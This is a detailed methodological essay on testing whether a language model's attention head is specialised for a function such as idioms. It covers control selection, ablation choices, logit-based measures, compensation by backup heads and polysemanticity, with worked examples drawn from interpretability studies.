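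To pass the more flexible tests, a circuit only had to be better than random ones. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, and the proposed circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to give strong evidence that it beats at least 90% of random circuits in general. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so failing the strict tests doesn't mean they are arbitrary.

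To test necessity, Shi and colleagues drew random circuits from two pools. When they drew only from connections outside the proposed circuit, removing any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. When they drew from the whole model, the docstring circuit no longer passed this test. That circuit comes from a very small transformer, so a random circuit of the same size probably includes some of its connections, and removing those also does damage.

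The same choice arises for sets of idiom heads. Excluding the candidates from the control pool shows whether they matter more than the remaining heads. Including them shows how often a randomly chosen set would match the candidates, but some control sets will then contain candidates. Either pool is valid, but a result means little unless the tester reports which one they used.

### Can matching remove the property under test?

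One objection to strict controls is that they can hide real specialisation. Suppose a head is specialised for idioms and shows it by attending strongly within them. Control heads that attend just as strongly within idioms are likely to be idiom heads too, so the candidate won't stand out from them and the tester will wrongly call it generic.

Das describes a clear case in which the control group consisted mostly of the heads under test. In Ultravox, 71 of the top 100 speaker-tracking heads were also in the top 100 of the text model it was built on. To test whether these heads were effective because they were shared, Das compared them with 71 heads drawn at random from Ultravox's top 100. Only 29 of those 100 weren't shared, so any draw of 71 had to include at least 42 shared heads, and in practice about 70% of the random heads were shared. The shared heads succeeded in 95% of trials and the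 random ones in 92%, but a difference that small is hard to interpret when the groups overlap so much.

The remedy is to match control heads to the candidate on properties measured outside the target class. Kadir and Sonntag measured attention to images on 200 unrelated pictures, not on the test questions. Similarly, a tester can match heads on their average output size in ordinary prose. A candidate that has large outputs on all text will then be compared with controls that do too. If its outputs are large only on idioms, the controls will be heads with small outputs in ordinary prose, and its response to idioms will stand out.

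This version of the objection does not undermine Bektursun's result, because the output-projection weights are the same size for every input. One could reasonably defend the claim that the model relies on head 28 more than on most heads by arguing that writing strongly is how the head does its job, so controlling for it is unfair. That argument does little to support the claim that the head is specialised, because large output weights would amplify whatever the head does on any input.

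Several heads in a layer may also specialise in the same kind of input. If layer 12 contains four idiom heads and the candidate has the smallest gap of the four, its p-value against the rest of the layer is 4/32, or 0.125. It fails the test, even though it may respond across idioms, respond less to other phrases and contribute to how the model processes idioms. The comparison tests whether the candidate is unusual in its layer, and a specialised head doesn't have to be. When a candidate ranks in the middle of its layer, the tester should therefore look at the heads with larger gaps. If they also prefer idioms to matched phrases on held-out items, the layer may contain a group of idiom heads. If they are the layer's rare-word and previous-token heads, the candidate's gap is no reason to treat it differently from them.

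## Remove the head and see what the model loses

A head can attend strongly within idioms and produce a large output vector even though nothing later in the model depends on it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer concentrated their attention almost equally, but only one had a large effect on the predictions when removed. Testing a head therefore requires removing or replacing its output, which researchers call ablation, and measuring what the model loses.

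### What to put in the head's place

An ablated head still has to output something, because the next step in the layer needs a vector of the usual length.

| Method | What replaces the head's output | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Later layers may rely on the head's average output |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a reference set of texts | Anything the reference texts have in common stays in |
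| Resample ablation | The head's output on another input | Content from the other input comes in |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when models learn to reason, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose the candidate head writes (2.0, 0.3) at the end of an idiom and (2.0, 0.1) at the end of an ordinary phrase. The 2.0 has nothing to do with idioms, but later layers may need it, and setting the output to zero removes it. Zero ablation gave noisy results in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps for this reason, and the researchers used mean ablation instead.

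The result of mean ablation depends on which texts are used to compute the average. The same researchers wanted to remove information about which name a sentence repeats, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. The original sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. Similarly, a head that signals "this is an idiom" may write nearly the same vector for every idiom, so replacing its output with an average over idioms would change almost nothing. An average over equal numbers of idioms and matched phrases is safer.

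With resample ablation, the tester can choose which property to change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over replacing outputs with zeros or means in most situations. Replacing the head's outputs on "The Colosseum is in" with its outputs on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question. For idioms, the tester can save the head's output at "bucket" in a sentence that uses the expression literally and insert it at "bucket" in one that uses it figuratively. If this has no effect, the result counts only against specialisation for figurative use, because the head may still matter for the expression in both sentences.

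Some of the loss measured after removing a head can come from whatever replaces its output. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call this "spoofing", the damage done by inserting misleading information, and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the input. To separate the two, they searched for the constant vector that does the least damage in a component's place. Like zeros, this constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from zeros must be spoofing. They tested the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small on the task from *Interpretability in the Wild*. For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampling, so most of the damage these methods measured was spoofing.

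If the tester searches for the best constant using only idioms, that constant may be the vector that signals an idiom, and a specialised head would then look unimportant. The search should use the matched phrases too.

Replacing a head's output with zeros can also overshoot the value it would have on the opposite kind of input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places replacement values on a scale where +1 is the value on the actual input, −1 is the value on a matched input of the opposite class, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose one component of the candidate's output is 3 on an idiom and 1 on its matched ordinary phrase. A replacement value of zero is then at −2 on the scale, past the ordinary phrase at −1. If the values were 3 and 2.8, it would be at −29. Mean ablation lands near the midpoint on average, but it can be far from it for individual pairs.

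Ablation can understate a head's effect as well, because of the rescaling step before the model calculates its logits. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter, and the rescaling then amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the resulting change:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

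Let r be the old scaling factor divided by the new one. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and r is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.3, or −0.006, so the head appears to do nothing. Rushing and Nanda measured r on the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its strongest direct effect. It was above 1 on all of these tokens under zero ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 91% under resample ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

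No single replacement for the head's output is right for every purpose, so the tester should try at least two. The conclusions can stay the same when the replacement changes. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports that switching from mean to resample ablation had little effect on its results. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the same conclusions whether they used zeros or means.

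### Intervene before the output projection

Each head has its own slice of a layer's numbers until the output projection mixes them. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer with 64 numbers each, so the projection takes in 768 numbers, and it also outputs 768. Code that sets the first 64 numbers to zero will therefore run without error before or after the projection, but those numbers belong to the first head only before it.

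Take a layer with two heads that output one number each, 2 and 1. Suppose the projection calculates

first result = head 1 + 3 × head 2 = 5
second result = 4 × head 1 − head 2 = 7

Removing head 1 before the projection gives (3, −1). Setting the first number of the output to zero after the projection gives (0, 7), which deletes part of head 2's contribution and leaves most of head 1's.

Huang found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a repeated sequence of four common single-token words, so that after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3" the correct answer was w4. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn, once with each placement. The effects under the two placements were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001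 and the lists again shared no heads.

A tester can catch this error with a short check. Huang's code verifies that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's slice, and that switching the intervention off restores the original output exactly. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* calculates the slice from the projection's actual input width, which also works for models whose heads share keys and values.

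The tester must also choose the tokens at which to remove the head's output. That study sets it to zero at every token. In a test for idioms, this would also remove anything the head does for the rest of the sentence, so removing the output only at the idiom's last token is a more focused first test.

### Why accuracy misses damage

GPT-2 Small answered 99.5% of Huang's copying items correctly, but none of the items in a second task, additions such as "Q: 7+5=". Accuracy on the additions therefore could not fall, whatever Huang removed. Copying accuracy would fall only if the damage was large enough for a wrong token to score higher than the right one.

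Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can reveal smaller changes. The intact model averaged −0.83 nats (natural-log units) on copying and −7.44 nats on arithmetic, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.44 and 0.0006. Losing 0.41 nats multiplies a probability by 0.66, so it would reduce 0.44 to 0.29. If every other token's probability stayed below 0.29, accuracy would not change.

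Raw probabilities are less useful. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

The same drop in the correct token's logit lowers its log-probability less when the model is already confident in that token. Lowering the logit by 1 reduces the log-probability by 0.62 nats if the token's probability was 0.5, but by only 0.017 nats if it was 0.99. A head that raises the correct token's logit equally for two classes of input could therefore seem specialised for the class with less predictable answers.

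The difference between two logits doesn't flatten out in this way, and it is the measure that Heimersheim and Nanda trust most. For an idiom, the tester could take the logit of a continuation that suits the figurative meaning and subtract the logit of one that suits the literal meaning. This difference can rise just because the literal continuation's logit fell, so the tester should look at both logits. In a factual recall experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of a sentence's subject appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

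### Huang's heads passed one test and not the other

Huang used the correct placement to choose the five heads with the largest losses on 100 copying items, and then to test them on another 100. The loss is the intact model's average log-probability for the correct answer minus the average after removing a head. Removing the five heads one at a time gave an average loss of 0.412 nats on the held-out items, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474.

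Random sets of five heads averaged 0.029 nats, and layer-matched sets averaged 0.051. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind reached 0.412 (p = 0.001 for both comparisons), so the tested heads matter for copying. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974).

Whether they are specialised for copying depends on what else suffers when they are gone. A simple measure is the specificity contrast:

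specificity contrast = loss on the target class − loss on the comparison class

Huang used arithmetic as the comparison. Removing the selected heads did 0.412 nats of damage to copying on average, 0.139 more than to arithmetic, so the average damage to arithmetic was 0.273. Arithmetic involves no copying of this kind, yet it suffered about two thirds as much damage. Random sets of heads had an average contrast between the two tasks of 0.011, but 7.8% of them had a contrast at least as large as that of the selected heads (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 items per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. Removing the selected heads again damaged copying more than removing either kind of control, but the contrast fell to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274.

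DistilGPT2 gave a different answer:

| | GPT-2 Small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on copying, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Loss on copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Loss on copying, layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Loss on arithmetic, selected heads (by subtraction) | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| Specificity contrast | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| p for the contrast | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In DistilGPT2, most of the damage was to copying. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic, but one comparison task can't show that they matter more for copying than for most other tasks. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the losses in both models may come from spoofing.

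Li and Subramani also found that components can matter for a task without being specific to it. In five models, they identified sets of heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered for each of six tasks. For most tasks, removing these sets did more damage than removing random sets of the same size and composition. But removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the sets for the other five tasks. The difference was 5.4 points when they chose the sets by a second method. Feed-forward blocks made up much of these sets, so the result may not hold for attention heads alone.

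Li and Subramani's comparison has an advantage over Huang's because they removed different sets of heads and measured the damage to the same task, so the starting probability was always the same. Huang removed the same heads and compared the damage across two tasks with different starting probabilities. A tester can do both, for example by checking whether removing the candidate hurts idioms more than removing a known rare-word head does.

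### Are heads in the first layers generic?

Of Huang's five GPT-2 heads, three are in the first layer and one is in the second. The copying task is a standard test for induction heads. Induction heads need a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the three first-layer heads can't be induction heads. They may supply information that induction heads use, but many other heads could use it too.

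*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports "universal heads", whose removal damages many abilities at once, in five of the six models tested. All 12 of the heads it lists are in the first two layers, which is a reason to be suspicious of early heads that seem specialised. Removing one of them from Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 percentage points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on general benchmarks, so someone who had tested only mathematics might have called it a mathematics head. The damaged model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and on one set of programming problems it always returned a function that checks for prime numbers.

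Layer-matched controls can miss such heads. If only a few heads in an early layer are universal, removing them will do far more damage than removing other heads in the layer, and the effect will replicate on held-out items. They will fail the test for specialisation only when the tester removes them on a different task. Huang's heads in GPT-2 Small fit this pattern, so they are probably at least partly generic. But the contrast is an average over five heads, so one of them could still be specific to copying.

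A head in an early layer isn't necessarily generic. In DistilGPT2, three of the five selected heads are in the first layer, yet the five had an average loss of only 0.094 nats on arithmetic.

After filtering out the universal heads, Bair and colleagues used the contrast to find much more specific ones. Removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 41 points, but the average on general benchmarks by only 1. Removing the same heads lowered the score on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, so they were not tied to one dataset.

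### The contrast for the candidate head

In the running example, the tester chooses a suitable next word for each idiom and each comparison phrase before removing anything. They then replace the candidate's output at the phrase's last token with its average over idioms and matched phrases. The invented results, in nats, are:

| | Intact model | Head removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 idioms | −2.00 | −2.30 | 0.30 |
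| 200 unmatched ordinary phrases | −1.60 | −1.70 | 0.10 |
| 200 phrases matched on token frequency | −1.90 | −2.15 | 0.25 |

The contrast is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 against unmatched phrases, which makes the head look specialised, but only 0.05 against matched phrases. The model uses this head for idioms, but almost as much for other phrases with rare tokens.

To see how precise the 0.05 is, the tester subtracts the loss on each matched phrase from the loss on its idiom. If these 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√200, or 0.035, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.12. The tester should also calculate the contrast for the other 31 heads in layer 12. If 11 of them have a contrast of at least 0.05, p is 12/32, or 0.375.

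A study should report both losses along with the contrast. A head with losses of 0.06 on idioms and 0.01 on matched phrases would have a contrast of 0.05. It would matter much less to the model than a head with the same contrast but much larger losses, but most of its effect would be on idioms.

### When other heads make up for the loss

Removing a single head often has little effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes an early study that removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Removing a head may have no effect because the model doesn't need it, or because other heads can do the same job.

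*Interpretability in the Wild* gives an example of the second case. Removing all the name mover heads reduced the model's preference for the correct name by only 5%, because other heads, which the paper calls backup name movers, took over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) similarly found that when they removed whole attention layers, a later layer compensated.

Rushing and Nanda found that, on ordinary text, later parts of a model compensate for the removal of a single head. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, but on average it was incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70%, which would leave 30% of the effect visible.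 A small loss is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant, though a loss very close to zero over hundreds of idioms is somewhat stronger.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the backup name movers. In the intact model, the correct name led by 2.57 logits. Removing the three main name movers reduced this lead only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

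Ahmad and colleagues argue that some components push against a signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal releases this opposition rather than switching on the backups. When they gradually varied the signal's strength, 68 of 81 later components changed roughly in a straight line, with no threshold at which they switched on. Most of these experiments concerned single neurons in a true-or-false task, but seven of the ten name-task heads they could test in GPT-2 Small followed the same pattern. Gong and colleagues' figures partly fit this account, because the backups were already contributing 0.57 before the removal. On either account, the loss after removing a head is not the same as the head's contribution.

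A tester can check for compensation by removing the candidate and holding the other heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. If the loss is larger than when the other heads are free to respond, those heads had been compensating. When Gong and colleagues did this for the eight known backups, the preference for the correct name fell by a further 0.57 logits. A milder version fixes only the attention weights of later heads, so they can't redirect their attention after the removal. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) used this version and found results similar to those of ordinary zero ablation.

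### Removing several heads at once

Removing several heads together can reveal a role that removing one head at a time misses. For example, if either of two heads is enough for the model to predict an idiom, removing one barely raises the loss on that idiom, but removing both might raise it by 0.4 nats.

Choosing the group is difficult. Gong and colleagues measure the damage from removing each of the other heads, first from the intact model and then after removing the main heads. The heads whose effect grows the most are the likely backups. Their score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. This fell to 40% when they started by removing three other heads instead of the main ones, chosen to cause similar damage at similar depths. The best standard importance score they calculated on the intact model reached 67%. A score based on which heads are active together reached 93%,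 but removing the heads it chose reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less closely. The method is less reliable outside this well-studied case. Over 12 further tests, its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the compensation they measured directly.

Bair and colleagues removed many random subsets of heads and used regression to estimate each head's effect. With 100 evaluations of the model, they found five heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing those found by testing all 1,024 heads one at a time. The regression assumes that the heads' effects are additive, which is false when one head can compensate for the loss of another.

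A large loss from removing a group of heads is hard to interpret. Removing many heads damages a model whatever those heads do, so the tester again needs layer-matched random groups for comparison. A single universal head can also cause most of a group's effect. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* removes heads cumulatively, taking the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on from a ranking. If performance collapses between 13 and 20 heads, any of the seven added heads could be responsible, or the model may have lost too many heads in total.

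To isolate the candidate's contribution, the tester can remove the group with and without it. Suppose that removing the three other layer-12 heads with the largest idiom gaps raises the loss by 0.10 nats on idioms and 0.08 on matched phrases, and that removing the candidate as well brings these increases to 0.60 and 0.52. The candidate then adds 0.50 on idioms and 0.44 on matched phrases, compared with 0.30 and 0.25 when removed alone. The other heads had been masking some of its importance, but its effect on idioms is still only 0.06 nats larger than its effect on matched phrases.

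## Check what else the head does

So far, the tester has measured the head only on idioms and phrases that resemble them. A head could pass all of these tests and also complete web addresses, which none of the test sentences contain. Researchers call a head with several unrelated functions polysemantic. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing such a head disrupts all of them at once, so the disruption shows that the head matters but not what it does.

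A polysemantic head, unlike a generic one, may respond to idioms as such and do other things on other inputs. It can still be specialised for idioms, but calling it "the idiom head" would be misleading.

### Most of a head's responses can be to other things

Suppose a head responds to 80% of idioms and 5% of other phrases, and 1% of the phrases in ordinary text are idioms. In 10,000 phrases there are 100 idioms, and the head responds to 80 of them. It also responds to 495 of the 9,900 other phrases. When the head responds, the phrase is an idiom only 80 times in 575, or about 14% of the time:

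(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.139

A test with 200 idioms and 200 other phrases does not show this. The same head would respond to 160 of the idioms and 10 of the other phrases, so 94% of its responses would be to idioms.

At least half of the head's responses in ordinary text will be to idioms only if it responds to no more than 0.8% of other phrases. A few hundred phrases are too few to show that the rate is that low. If the head responds to none of 200, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is still 1.9%, and at that rate only 30% of its responses would be to idioms. The tester needs thousands of ordinary phrases, preferably from running text.

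The calculation counts all responses equally, though. If the head responds barely above the threshold to other phrases but far above it to idioms, idioms could account for most of what the head writes. The tester therefore has to look at the strength of the responses as well as their number.

### The strongest examples can mislead

The obvious way to find a head's other jobs is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages where the head responds most strongly, but this can mislead if all the text comes from one source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied neurons, meaning single components of the vector that BERT produces for a sentence in its last layer. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences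 described dated events, and in novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each set looked coherent, but anyone who used only one would have described the neuron wrongly. Across four collections of text, the neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

They also tested how easily people find patterns by giving two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences were selected. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets chosen using a random direction in BERT's vector space, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gave no confidence intervals, and the samples were small (25 neurons and 29 random sets). But the Wilson intervals, 61–91% for neurons and 5–31% for random sentences, don't overlap.

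Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute part of the illusion to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction resemble each other. They didn't test attention heads, but a head's strongest responses could easily cluster in the same way. They recommend using several datasets. A tester should also include randomly chosen passages, to see how often the person labelling the passages finds a pattern in the random ones.

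### Sample weak and middling responses too

In the running example, the tester takes a million tokens of novels, news, forum posts and computer code. Nobody has marked where phrases begin and end in this text, so the tester records the length of the candidate's output at every token. They sort the tokens by that length, draw 100 from each of several bands and label them without knowing which band they came from. The invented results for the top 10% of tokens are:

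| Band | Tokens in band | Idioms in sample | Other phrases with a rare token in sample | Estimated idioms in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 40 | 50 | 400 |
| Next 0.9% | 9,000 | 6 | 70 | 540 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 1 | 45 | 900 |

A tester who read only the top band would find that 40% of the responses were to idioms. Over all three bands, idioms account for an estimated 1,840 of 100,000 responses, or about 2%, while other phrases with a rare token account for nearly half. The estimate for the widest band depends on a single idiom in the sample, and the true number of idioms there could be anywhere from about 160 to 4,900, so that band needs a larger sample.

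*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports a search of this kind, which found that head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 Small does mostly one thing. When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour a second "love", and making it less likely helps the model predict "war". Other researchers had already found heads like this in narrower tests and called them negative name movers or "anti-induction" heads, but both were probably doing the same job.

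McDougall and colleagues began with the 5% of predictions in ordinary web text on which the head had the most effect. These accounted for half of its benefit to the model, and 80% of those sampled met three criteria for copy suppression. The researchers then covered the rest of the range by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression:

effect explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head's direct effect removed)

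If copy suppression were all the head did, deleting everything else wouldn't change the predictions, and the result would be 100%. It was 76.9% over all the text, and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions the head affected most. Looking only at those predictions would have made the head seem more specialised than it is. The remaining 23% over all the text may come from other functions, or from copy suppression that the researchers' simplified version doesn't reproduce.

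### Successor heads do more than count

*Successor Heads* reports a less clear-cut result for heads that continue sequences, for example by turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". A head qualifies if it ranks the correct successor above every other item of the same kind for more than half of the tokens in a test set of numbers, days, months and letters. This test alone would suggest that the heads are specialised for sequences, but it doesn't check what they do with other kinds of input.

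The researchers then ran the head with the highest score in Pythia-1.4B on 128 randomly chosen passages of 512 tokens each. They found the places where the head's direct effect made the correct next token more likely and sorted them by what the head seemed to be doing. Continuing a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the total improvement. About a third came from three other behaviours:

- completing acronyms, such as "OSD" when the head attends to "Defense"
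- copying an earlier token
- predicting a later item that isn't the next one, such as "third" after "first"

The other 28.7% fitted none of these categories. Succession, which gave the head its name, is therefore its largest job, but accounts for less than two fifths of its measured benefit. Even that share may be too high, because the researchers counted a case as succession if the correct token followed any of the five tokens the head attended to most, and some of these matches will be coincidences.

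### Breaking a head's output into features

Reading samples is slow, and a job that comes up once in 100,000 tokens may never appear in them. A sparse autoencoder offers a faster search. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's output as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few of them for each token:

layer's output ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

The directions d are called features, each f is the strength of one feature at the current token, and b is a constant. Almost all the strengths are zero at any one token. As a result, the network tends to learn features that each correspond to something that recurs in the text, such as being inside a question.

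Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to every attention layer of GPT-2 Small. They joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end, before the output projection mixes them. Each feature therefore divides into 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes:

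head's share of a feature = length of the head's slice / sum of the lengths of all slices

In a made-up layer with three heads, slices of length 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 would give the first head a share of 0.9/1.5, or 60%. This share depends only on the autoencoder's weights. To find which head activated a feature in a particular sentence, the researchers instead calculated each head's contribution from its actual output.

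For each of the 144 heads, they read examples of the ten features in which the head had the largest share.

| The ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| In two clear groups | 4 |
| More mixed | 118 |

Only the 14 heads in the first row, about 10%, were candidates for having a single job. Kissane and colleagues warn that ten features is a small sample and that ranking them by share is imperfect. A head with two jobs could appear to have one if features for one job filled all ten places, so they regard a coherent set of features as only weak evidence for a single job. The autoencoder may also have learned some misleading features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) cautions that a feature can look coherent on its strongest examples but stop activating when someone rewords the sentence. Kissane and colleagues also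 looked at examples from randomly chosen levels of activation, which reduces this risk but doesn't test rewording.

The researchers confirmed one case without the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses, such as the string of characters after "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote test sets for both tasks and removed each of the 12 heads in layer 10 in turn. Removing head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

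This is good evidence that the head matters for two very different tasks, but a head that matters for nearly everything would also rank first on both. Testing a third task, unrelated to any of the head's top features, would help show whether the head is specialised for these two tasks or matters for most tasks.

### The number of jobs depends on how finely you divide them

All ten features of GPT-2 Small's head 5.10 track the topic of the text and make related words more likely. Kissane and colleagues counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but they acknowledge that one could also call it a general "context" head with a single function. They describe their estimate that about 90% of heads are polysemantic as a lower bound, but cases like this one could make it too high.

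The same problem affects a much larger count. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. It excluded attention sinks and divided the rest of each head's attention among 12 operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. Only one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. For the median head, the largest operation took 23% of the attention. Merging the operations into four families raised the number of nearly pure heads to 191.

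Oskin's categories mostly describe where a head attends, not what the text means. A head that attended only within idioms would look diffuse if the idioms varied in length, because it would attend over different distances. The census is therefore strong evidence that few heads follow one simple positional rule, but much weaker evidence that few have a single function.

Before looking at the results, a tester should decide how broad a job can be and still count as one job. "Responds to fixed phrases" might be one job that includes idioms, song titles and legal formulas, but "responds to idioms and to closing brackets" is two jobs under any reasonable description.

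The best figures point against Kadem and Zheng's suggestion that larger models have more polysemantic heads because they seem to pack more functions into each one. The figures come from *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, in which Elhelo and Geva (2024) searched for 20 relations, such as country to capital and verb to past tense, without running any text through the models. They used each head's weights to calculate which output tokens it favours for each input token. A head counted as implementing a relation if it strongly favoured the right answer for at least 15% of the pairs.

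Elhelo and Geva grouped the relations into four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads that implemented any relation had relations from more than one category. The share was 20% in two Pythia models and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. However, a list of 20 relations leaves out most of what a large model can do, so its heads may have many other functions. The method found further functions in every previously named head they checked.

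Searching the weights covers the whole vocabulary, including words a sample of text might not contain. But it works on pairs of single tokens, and Elhelo and Geva expect it to miss idioms. It could reveal other jobs the candidate head does without confirming the one under test.

A set of heads that contributes to several tasks can matter more for some than for others. When Elhelo and Geva removed the country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B, accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to 0%, while accuracy on other relations stayed at about 90%. Removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives cut accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20%, but accuracy on other relations also fell, from 92% to 63%.

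### Specialised within a generic type

Kissane and colleagues also found a difference between two heads that a standard test would put in the same group. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 Small are both induction heads, which attend to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Judging by its features, 5.1 does this mainly when at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text. If a text contains "spill the beans", such a head would attend to "beans" at a later "spill the" but mostly ignore it at "clean the", where only "the" matches.

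To test this, the researchers found real passages with a match of two or more tokens and replaced one of the matching tokens with a random one, so that only the current token still matched. They measured the induction score, which is the average attention to the token that induction would predict. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. In separate tests on random repeated sequences, 5.1 scored below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 with longer matches, whereas 5.5 scored 0.7 with only one matching token.

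A head like 5.1 could easily be mistaken for an idiom head on text that repeats its idioms, because it would respond to a repeated idiom but not to a phrase that shares only the idiom's last word or two. Sensitivity to longer matches may be common. Oskin found that, of 107 heads in Mistral-7B that respond clearly to a repeated token, 101 respond at least 1.5 times as strongly when the match is longer.

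Changing one property of the input at a time can show the limits of what a head does. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help models interpret ambiguous words, for example by attending from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly". One head in Pythia-14M gave the clarifying word an average weight of 0.76. Because that word always came directly before the ambiguous one, a previous-token head could have done the same. Rivière and Trott therefore subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous token, put "kind of" between the two words, and replaced the adjectives with verbs. The heads they had identified in Pythia-14M often failed to attend to the clarifying word when its position or part of speech changed, but several in the larger Pythia-410M still did. The same changes would be useful for testing a candidate idiom head, since many idioms allow an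 extra word, as in "spill the proverbial beans".

### When several heads share one job

The tests so far can also miss a job that several heads share. Suppose four heads each respond to a different 50 of the tester's 200 idioms. Each head has a response rate of only 25% and would fail the test, but together they cover every idiom.

Kissane and colleagues found features like this, including one that several heads contribute to, for questions that begin with "Which". *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common such sharing is. For each attention layer of Pythia-160M, the researchers trained a substitute made of about 6,000 small units that each write in only one direction. They then counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit's output. About half the units came mainly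 from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three.

One of these units predicts "you" when the current word was followed by "you" earlier in the text. Heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute to it almost equally, but in a general test of induction, 5.0 scored 4.00 and 5.7 scored only 0.62. A tester who ranked heads by that test would treat 5.7 as a minor induction head and miss that it contributes about half of this unit's effect. The proportions may depend on the method, since dividing up the layers another way could produce different units.

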